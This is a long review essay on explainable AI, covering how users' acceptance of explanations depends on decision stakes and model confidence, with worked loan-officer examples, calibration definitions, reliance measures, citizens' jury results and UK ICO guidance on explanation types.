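# Whether the explanations users accept depend on the decision and on the model's confidence

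## What explanation, acceptance and confidence mean in these studies

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Explainable AI is the study of how to show that person why the system gave its advice, and much of the field consists of experiments on how people respond. For example, a loan officer might see an applicant's income, debts and credit history alongside a machine-learning model's prediction, "likely to repay, 62%". The screen also gives some reasons for the prediction, such as that the applicant's steady income counts in their favour and the size of the loan counts against them. The officer then decides whether to approve the loan.

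The officer is the end user, the person who receives the prediction and acts on it, usually with no training in machine learning. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Experiments sometimes mix the two roles. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026; XAI stands for explainable AI), participants read about Kate, whose bank had accepted her loan application, and chose which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to the customer. Their answers may be a fair guide to what applicants want to hear, but not to what would help the officer decide.

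A yes-or-no loan prediction is also close to what most of this research has tested. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), experiments on how people use AI advice surged around 2020 and typically involved models that output a single label, such as "repay" or "default". Their results may not carry over to a chatbot that writes three paragraphs of advice.

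### What the officer might see

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built almost exactly this screen. They recruited 288 people online, most of whom had little experience of lending. After a practice round, each person decided on eight loan applications. The advice came from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right on about 83% of test cases. Some participants saw no advice. Others saw the prediction with a confidence score and the model's overall accuracy, and the rest saw all of this plus one kind of explanation.

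The most studied kind of explanation highlights features. The officer sees a bar for each attribute of the application, green if it pushed the model towards acceptance and purple if it pushed towards rejection, and a longer bar means a stronger push. An explanation by example lists the three past applications most like the present one, with the model's prediction for each, and the officer has to make the comparison. A rule has the form "if the credit history is good and the income is above a certain figure, then accept". Cau and Spano printed two numbers beside each rule, one for how reliably it predicts the model's output and one for how many applications it covers.

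A contrast, or counterfactual explanation, describes a change that would have flipped the prediction. For an applicant predicted to default, it might read "had income been higher, the model would have predicted repayment". Kate's feedback was a related type, an "even if" explanation, which describes a change that would have left the prediction the same.

Another kind of explanation is the written rationale, a short text in ordinary language that language models can now produce for almost any task. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used two versions in a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants and a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B. A verdict explanation gave reasons for calling a claim true or false. An uncertainty explanation gave reasons for the model's confidence or uncertainty, such as a contradiction between two source documents. On the loan screen,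 a verdict explanation would be "likely to repay, because income has been steady for six years". An uncertainty explanation would be "only 62%, because the steady income suggests repayment but the two missed payments suggest otherwise".

### Confidence and calibration

The 62% is the model's confidence, or its estimated probability that this particular prediction is correct. The model estimates confidence separately for each applicant, unlike accuracy, which describes the model as a whole and was 83% in Cau and Spano's experiment.

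Whether the officer should believe the number depends on calibration, the match between confidence and the share of predictions that prove correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave what has become the standard definition. Out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

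$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The bank could collect every past application marked "likely to repay, 62%" and count how many of those borrowers repaid. If about 62 in 100 did, the model is calibrated at that level; if 45 did, it is overconfident. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, then 100 more at 90% and gets 70 right. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

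A calibrated confidence score can still be useless. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) drew its test cases from 1.3 million completed loans, of which borrowers repaid about 80% in full. A model that gave every applicant in that pool an 80% chance of repaying would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help a loan officer identify the riskier applicants.

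A model's confidence can also be much too high on average and still separate the problems it solves from those it doesn't rather well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open conjectures in geometry and then attempt them. Over the 87 problems that counted, the average estimate was 62%, but the model solved nine, or 10%. Even so, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

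A screen that shows "62%" needs calibration, because the officer will read the figure as a probability. An adaptive explanation, one whose form changes from case to case, could rely on ranking alone if it only showed a fuller account for the least certain tenth of applications.

Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some later families were both accurate and well calibrated. Researchers usually measure a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were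 correct. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which is a problem for anyone relying on stated confidence for a warning on hard cases.

Systems from 2026 differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models did not always beat older ones.

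Cau and Spano computed "confidence" from the model's uncertainty as a score from 0 to 100, and the low scores ran from 9 to 43. These scores can't be the probability that the model's answer is right, because a model choosing between two outcomes would not output an answer to which it gave a 9% probability; it would output the other.

### Two reasons for a low number

Low confidence can come from too little knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or from a situation that more data of the same kind would not settle (aleatoric uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A person guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails can do no better than even odds, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because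 a dictionary would resolve it.

The same figure on the loan screen can have different causes. An applicant who earns a living from beekeeping in three countries might get 62% because the training data contain almost nobody similar, in which case adding more such borrowers to the data would help. Another applicant might get 62% because, among thousands of people with the same record, some repaid and some did not, and adding thousands more would not change the figure.

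The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. Measuring something new about each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty (*JUCAL*, 2026), so the bank might do better if it also knew which employers were about to close. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation, since even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

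If the officer must decide the loan this minute, they may not need to know which kind of uncertainty it is, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge. The distinction matters when the officer can wait, refer the case or ask for documents, since new information is worth seeking only where it could change the answer. User experiments have drawn on both kinds. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues sorted handwritten digits and written reviews by the model's epistemic uncertainty. They estimated it by running a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs varied. For the user's own uncertainty, they looked for ambiguous or noisy material, such as a digit that could be a four or a nine.

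### Four things called acceptance

When a study reports that people "accept" an explanation, it may mean that they want one, rate it well, agree with the advice it accompanies, or decide better because of it. The officer could want reasons for every refusal and none for routine approvals, but that preference would not show whether the reasons help once they are given.

Ratings usually come from questionnaires. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. It separates satisfaction from goodness, a judgement that someone can make about an explanation out of context. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reproduces the satisfaction scale as eight statements that users agree or disagree with, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and "is useful to my goals".

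The weak word in the definition is "feel", because users' impressions of a system can differ from how well they perform with it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes an experiment with 200 people and a system that labelled the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the system seemed to users but not how well they predicted its output. The paper also cites *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) for evidence that users can prefer and trust the interface with which they perform worse.

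Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the model's prediction, right or wrong. Overreliance is following the prediction when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following the prediction when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Published papers use these words loosely. Cau and Spano measured agreement and called it reliance. In the 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, "reliance" meant which part of the screen people based their decision on.

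To see why the difference matters, suppose the officer handles 100 applications, and the model's advice is right on 70 and wrong on 30.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| Agreement (of 100) | 65 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 77 | 66 |

Agreement goes up by 19 and correct decisions go down by 11. In any yes-or-no decision, if explanations lead the officer to follow $a$ more pieces of right advice and $b$ more pieces of wrong advice, agreement changes by $a + b$ and correct decisions by $a - b$. Here $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 15. If a study reported only agreement, these explanations would look successful.

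Jakubik and colleagues showed that an agreement rate alone doesn't determine how accurate a user is. If a model is right two times in three and the user agrees with it two times in three, the user's accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice the user rejects. In their pilot, 121 people got advice from a tree-based lending model. Participants who saw the expected profit or loss from each choice followed 71% of the wrong advice, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanation, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was about 66% in both groups because those who saw the forecasts also tended to follow right advice more often, so accuracy alone would not have revealed any change in how often participants followed advice.

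Following advice doesn't show that it changed the decision, because the officer may have meant to approve the loan anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first decision differs from the advice. An officer who abandons a correct decision to follow wrong advice has overrelied, and one who abandons a wrong decision to follow correct advice has relied correctly. This measure requires asking people for their decision both before and after they see the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed did this. They conclude that neither agreement rates nor ratings of trust and confidence show whether reliance is appropriate.

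Explanations that people rate highly sometimes also improve their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people on logic questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got the best ratings for clarity and raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when people saw only the AI's answer. A separate group of 27 people worked on visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy was 37% unaided, 50% after they saw the AI's answer and 49% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after the explanation.

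In Cau and Spano's loan task, by contrast, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature highlights. Their accuracy was somewhat higher with counterfactuals, though the main test (p = 0.015) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01.

### The decision and the model's confidence

Acceptability, in any of these senses, could vary with the stakes of the decision, the kind of task and the user's existing doubts. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) offers a small example from lending. People preferred a ranking of the important factors to a counterfactual when the loan was approved, but no format had a significant lead when it was refused. That seems sensible, because a counterfactual can show a person who was refused a loan what to change.

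The kind of explanation users accept could also vary with the model's confidence. Cau and Spano found that a high confidence score multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4, even though, in their eight cases, only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. People clearly respond to the score, but to learn whether a kind of explanation that serves the officer well at 95% still does so at 62%, we would need an experiment that varies both the explanation and the confidence.

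## How the stakes of a decision change the demand for explanations

People tend to say they want more explanation when more is at stake. A loan officer, for example, may not care why a model approved a $200 overdraft but will probably want to know why it turned down a mortgage. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also advises organisations that explain AI decisions to consider the impact of the system. But the link between stakes and demand for explanations is weaker when getting one means accepting lower accuracy, making extra effort or risking an awkward discovery.

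### What people say when explanations are free

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They collected the answers between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants read short descriptions of an AI system and gave their opinions without using it, so the answers are hypothetical. "Explainable" meant that someone could explain the AI's decisions in non-technical terms.

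In the first study, 170 Americans each rated 20 uses of AI on how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read that the AI only made a recommendation to a person, and half that it made the decision itself. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so people did not seem to care less about explanations when a human made the final decision.

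In the earlier study, two of the researchers sorted the applications by stakes themselves, after collecting the data. In the follow-up studies, nine raters who did not know the hypotheses sorted them, and the samples (258 people in the US and 246 in the UK) matched the national populations in age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers also replaced "explainable" with "understandable", in case the first word had influenced people's answers. In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones, a large difference on a five-point scale. Medium-stakes applications fell in between.

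Reviewing parole differs from organising pictures in many ways besides the stakes. High-stakes systems, for example, often ration something, such as medical care, jobs or loans, and people may want reasons mainly to check that the rationing is fair. The nine raters found no application with low stakes and high scarcity, so these surveys could not separate the effect of stakes from the effect of scarcity.

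Nussberger and colleagues therefore wrote their own cases, with four versions of each of five decisions: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine case, the flu could be mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. Eighty-four Americans rated all four versions of every case. Another 36 had failed the comprehension questions twice, which suggests that the idea of an explainable AI was not easy to grasp.

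High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Neither effect depended on the other. The paper reports standardised effects (Cohen's *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.33 for stakes and 0.19 for scarcity. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.33 would mean that a randomly chosen high-stakes rating exceeded a randomly chosen low-stakes rating about 59% of the time. So stakes affect how important people say an explanation is, even with the type of decision held fixed, but high-stakes and low-stakes ratings overlap a great deal.

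People also wanted explanations from models of very different accuracy. In another study, 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for four versions of each AI, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They cared slightly less about explanations for the more accurate versions, but the average rating never dropped below 3.72 out of 5. Because these accuracy rates describe whole models, the study doesn't show whether people want more explanation for a single prediction the model is unsure about.

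### When explanations cost accuracy

People can call everything important on a rating scale, but the next two studies required participants to choose between accuracy and explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They read in the instructions that, in practice, more accurate systems are often harder to explain.

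The first 112 people set the slider, on average, on the accuracy side, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. High stakes moved it a further 0.42 points towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30 points. People were most willing to give up explanations for accuracy in the cases where they had rated explanations most important.

The two results are consistent because the importance ratings and the slider measure different things. Let $E$ be how much a person values an explanation and $A$ how much they value accuracy. The ratings measure $E$, while the slider measures something like $E - A$. If a deadly flu raises $E$ by one unit and $A$ by two, people will rate explanations as more important and also give them up for accuracy more readily. Nussberger and colleagues did not ask people to rate the importance of accuracy alone, so this is an inference, but it is plausible. An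 explanation is partly a means of checking that a decision is correct, and someone who has to choose between a correct decision and the means of checking it may well choose the correct decision, especially if a mistake could kill them.

This result calls for some caution. Nussberger and colleagues defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer "mistakes", and they suspect that the word made accuracy sound more attractive. The slider also imposed a trade-off that does not always exist, since a simple model sometimes predicts as well as a complicated one. They also worry about the preference for accuracy itself, because an opaque system that works may fail in ways that nobody foresees, and the damage will be greatest where the stakes are high.

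The effect of stakes also depended on the study design. In the study with 112 people, everyone saw all four versions of each decision, so the difference between a mild flu and a deadly one was easy to notice. In a larger study with 1,344 Americans, each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. People still favoured accuracy on average, and high stakes still strengthened that preference, but the standardised effect of stakes halved, from 0.12 to 0.06. With a *d* of 0.06, a randomly chosen person in the high-stakes group would lean further towards accuracy than one in the low-stakes group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if stakes made no difference. The effect of scarcity shrank to 0.03.

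The published effect size of 0.06 may be a little too low. The gap between high and low stakes was 0.28 slider points, and the reported mean and test statistic imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The effect would then be about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still small.

Nussberger and colleagues think that people react to stakes mainly when they can compare them, which seems plausible. An officer who handles both overdrafts and mortgages sees the contrast regularly, but an applicant usually gets one decision and has nothing to compare it with. A rule that gives more explanation for more serious decisions would therefore probably match the officer's sense of what needs explaining better than the applicant's. However, the figure of 0.06 concerns the trade-off. Every participant in the experiment on plain importance ratings saw low and high stakes side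 by side, so that experiment does not show how much of its larger effect would remain without the comparison.

### Why jurors put accuracy first in health care

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two five-day citizens' juries for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that hears experts, discusses a policy question and votes on it. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 36 jurors who roughly matched the population of England, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. They paid each juror £500.

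The question was whether AI systems should give an explanation even if that makes their decisions less accurate. Some expert witnesses argued for one side, and others gave a neutral account. Three people with no interest in the outcome checked the materials for bias.

On the third and fourth days, the jurors chose between the same three AI systems for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and assessing offenders in the criminal justice system. System A was an expert system whose reasoning anyone could trace from start to finish, but it was less accurate than a human expert. System B, a random forest, was as accurate as human experts and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning and was more accurate than human experts, but gave no explanation.

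| Votes (of 36) | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A missed stroke is usually more serious than a missed interview because it can kill the patient. If high stakes alone made people insist on an explanation, System A should have done best in health care, but it got only one vote out of 72 there.

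The jurors also answered a simpler question about how important it was for the individual to receive an explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 26 called it very or fairly important for criminal justice, 24 for recruitment, 13 for kidney transplants and 10 for strokes. This is at odds with Nussberger and colleagues, whose participants thought explanations more important for allocating vaccines than for hiring. The jurors had spent days considering what might be lost by requiring an explanation, which may have influenced even this answer. They may also have distinguished between a diagnosis, which is a question of fact, and a decision about who gets a scarce vaccine, but that doesn't explain the low figure for kidney transplants.

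The jurors' reasons suggest that they were considering what people could do with an explanation. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and some jurors pointed out that patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group said about the kidney case that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to do better next time. An offender might learn what to change, and an explanation could start a conversation with the authorities.

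The jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside health care. They did not think a job necessarily had one best candidate, so it was unclear what would make a shortlist accurate. They thought data on applicants and offenders were more likely to be subjective or biased, and that people could spot the bias more easily if the system gave reasons. A few countered that human recruiters and police officers are biased too, and that an AI might correct their bias. Nobody raised bias in the stroke scenario. In the kidney scenario, some jurors worried that the data would favour patients who were already well enough to receive a transplant.

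On this account, the overdraft and the mortgage are more alike than they seemed, because a refused borrower can correct an error, pay off a debt or complain of discrimination in either case. The borrower has more reason to do so for the mortgage because the sum is larger.

There were only 36 jurors, and their votes on recruitment differed by city. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while those in Manchester split evenly among the three systems. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the other two, the witnesses were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. The gap between the health scenarios and the other two might have been wider if a rejected applicant or a former prisoner had spoken, or the kidney patient's testimony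 might have created much of it.

The jurors were also imagining themselves as decision subjects, whereas doctors are end users who may have to justify a decision to the patient. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% of those who responded preferred explainable AI, although the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

### Newer studies of the same choice

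A larger experiment has since found the same difference between health care and other fields, though much weaker. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, mostly in the UK, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. They could choose a fully transparent system that was right 75% of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85% of the time, or a completely opaque one that was right 95% of the time. Each participant saw one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

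Overall, about a third of the participants chose each system. The odds of preferring accuracy were 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. The fitted model implies that, among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring. Around 90% of the jurors chose the most accurate system in health care. Their five days of discussion may have produced the stronger consensus, but the two groups also had different roles and information. The jurors' medical cases, which involved strokes and kidneys, were also more frightening than the slow retinal disease the participants considered.

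The researchers chose four high-stakes settings, so the differences between them are hard to attribute to stakes alone. The results for credit scoring resembled those for hiring, as the jurors' reasoning would suggest. But the setting, the wording and the need to justify the choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in what people chose. Personality explained some of the rest. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy working out how technology functions tended to choose transparency. Participants who would have to justify their choice seemed to favour accuracy, but the effect appeared or disappeared depending on whom the researchers excluded, and they decided not to interpret it.

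Patients can prefer accuracy to explanations in medicine and still care about explanations. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,030 people from the general population of Germany. Respondents read about hospital AI systems that differed in reliability, transparency, cost and independence from human control. These features varied separately, so respondents did not have to trade one for another, and the researchers could estimate how much each affected attitudes. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in attitudes and transparency up to 4%, while cost and independence explained less than 2% each. Respondents strongly disapproved of systems whose results nobody could trace. These findings are consistent with people valuing both accuracy and explanations, but accuracy more, and they make the apparent contradiction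 in Nussberger and colleagues' results easier to believe.

### Whether people look at an explanation

All of these people were talking about systems they would never use. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave participants a decision about real money and recorded whether they chose to look at the explanation.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant acted as a loan officer for a private American lender and allocated a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose to see the prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of it. Some explanations covered only the borrowers' finances, while others also showed how race and gender had contributed to the risk score. Chan's registered plan, *Preference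 for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants in the main experiment, who would know that their answers would decide how the loan was allocated if the researcher randomly drew their response.

According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, one group of participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while the other group's $1.00 bonus depended on repayment. The second group therefore had a personal stake in getting the prediction right. If higher stakes increase the demand for explanations, this group should have looked at explanations more often.

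About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction and more likely to skip the explanation. They were 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip it, according to Altiorem. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the gap was about 10 points when the experiment drew attention to the explanation as a way to check fairness.

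Chan attributes the difference between the pay groups to wilful ignorance. Loan officers who never look at the explanation can take the bonus and assume that the model was fair, but they could not follow its advice with a clear conscience if they knew it had marked someone down for being a woman or not being white. In support of this, the difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. It also shrank when participants believed that the explanation was purely financial, so a general dislike of extra reading does not account for it.

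The explanation could change decisions. Altiorem reports that people who learned that race and gender had raised the risk score were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split of the money. Other participants, who could pay to reduce someone's bonus, imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) draws on the psychology of information-seeking to propose that people judge an explanation by its instrumental, hedonic and cognitive value, or roughly by whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will help them understand. Higher stakes can raise the instrumental value and lower the hedonic value. For example, a loan officer who earns a bonus when borrowers repay has more reason to get the decision right, but also finds bad news about the model more unpleasant.

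For the borrowers, though, $10,000 was at stake in both groups. Only the officer's own interest varied, and it conflicted with fairness. Chan's experiment therefore shows that an officer with a great deal to gain can be a poor judge of how much explanation a decision needs, which is a problem for any system that shows explanations only on request. It doesn't show that people generally avoid explanations of important decisions.

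A second experiment removed the question of fairness and found another reason why people may ask for too little explanation. Participants predicted whether earlier borrowers had repaid and said how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's label. When the AI labeled a loan "high risk" and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment, for example, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This ought to make the explanation worth more, because it would tell them whether the label was based on the gap, in which case they could disregard it, or on something else, in which case they should take it seriously.

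On average, the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they were guided through the reasoning. Without that guidance, they may have felt that they already knew enough. They had no guilt to avoid here, and the explanation would have improved their predictions. Demand for an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help.

### Whether high stakes make people check the advice

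Users who open an explanation must still make the effort to read it, compare it with the case and notice if something is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers had blamed cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation in those experiments had taken about as much work as doing the task alone.

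Their account is verbal, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is right, $q$ the chance that the user will be right after checking, $b$ the reward for a correct answer and $c$ the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile if

$$(q - p)\,b > c$$

A good explanation reduces the effort of checking an AI's answer, $c$, while higher stakes raise the benefit of checking, $b$. Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time and that checking catches every error. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent on average, and hardly anyone would bother. If it earns 50 cents, checking is worth ten cents on average.

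Five studies with a total of 731 participants tested this using mazes, whose difficulty the researchers could control. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Seeing a highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, tracing the path is much less work than solving the maze, and people who saw it followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the suggested exit.

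The explanation also had to be easy to check. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people followed wrong advice about as often as they did with no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people don't stick with an AI's answer once they can see that it is wrong.

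The fourth study tested the effect of stakes by having 114 people solve large mazes. Each correct answer was worth one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower when the answer was worth more, with or without the highlighted path. The highlighted path also reduced overreliance.

Finally, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with the path shown as well. The second amount was adjusted until they had no preference between the two. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under two cents. The sums are trivial, but the choices fit the cost-benefit account's predictions.

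People work harder for 50 cents than for one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the same of high-stakes decisions in general, but noted that they hadn't tested any and that fear of a serious loss might change people's behaviour in other ways.

A later experiment suggests that the stakes of a decision do change the demand for explanations. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 "X-rays" alone, then judged them again with advice from a small image classifier that was right on 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening, saw an on-screen warning and could earn £4.50, but under a stricter standard of accuracy.

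Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people more accurate and less prone to overreliance. When they had the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer to decide than the low-stakes group, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. Among people whose first answer was correct, taking longer was generally associated with keeping that answer when the AI's advice was wrong. This pattern weakened under high stakes, where people seem to have used the extra time to talk themselves out of their correct answers.

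With 52 participants, this result could easily be due to chance. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so the threat to an imaginary creature may not have changed how much they felt was at stake. If the finding is real, it fits the inequality better than it first appears to. A larger reward makes checking attractive only if $q$ is greater than $p$, meaning that the user is more likely to be right after checking than the AI is. In a maze, anyone who follows the path can find out whether it leads to the exit. Johnson's X-rays were hard to judge, and the classifier gave no reasons, so looking longer might not have resolved the user's doubts. A person who is unsure and has more to lose may then decide that relying on the AI is safer. Johnson similarly suggests that people under pressure may defer when they can't verify their own judgement, or may want to share the responsibility.

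None of these three behavioural experiments fully tests the common-sense claim. Chan measured whether people looked at explanations but kept the size of the loan fixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward by only 49 cents. Johnson raised the stakes without offering any explanation. They do suggest that higher stakes improve decisions only if people can use the extra effort to find out whether the advice is right.

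The highlighted path contains everything a person needs to check the answer. If the path crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that most explanations do not contain this much. If a green bar shows that steady income counted in an applicant's favour, a loan officer can confirm that the income is steady and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

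## Which kinds of explanation suit which tasks and settings

People may want different kinds of explanation in different settings, and official UK guidance builds on this idea. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, produced *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The guidance covers what an explanation can contain and how an organisation should choose the contents for a particular decision.

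### What the UK guidance recommends

The guidance appeared in May 2020, according to Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, and it is mainly about what to tell decision subjects. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation. For a refused mortgage, they might look like this:

| Type | What the borrower might learn |
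|---|---|
| Rationale | Two missed payments counted most against the application |
| Responsibility | Which team runs the system, and who can review the decision |
| Data | Which records the bank used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | A similar applicant of another ethnicity would have had the same result |
| Safety and performance | How often the model is right, and how uncertain its results are |
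| Impact | What the refusal means for the borrower, and what could have led to a better outcome |

Most user experiments compare a much narrower range of explanations. Highlighted features, similar examples and rules are all ways of giving a rationale, and a confidence score would come under safety and performance. So an experiment that finds no difference between feature highlights and rules doesn't show whether borrowers would find a contact name useful.

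The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that should decide which types of explanation come first: the domain (the sector, such as health care or lending), the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO considers the domain perhaps the most important. People in safety-critical settings will want to hear about safety and performance, while those in settings with a history of discrimination will want to hear about fairness. Where the impact on the person is high, the ICO suggests explanations of fairness, of safety and performance, and of impact.

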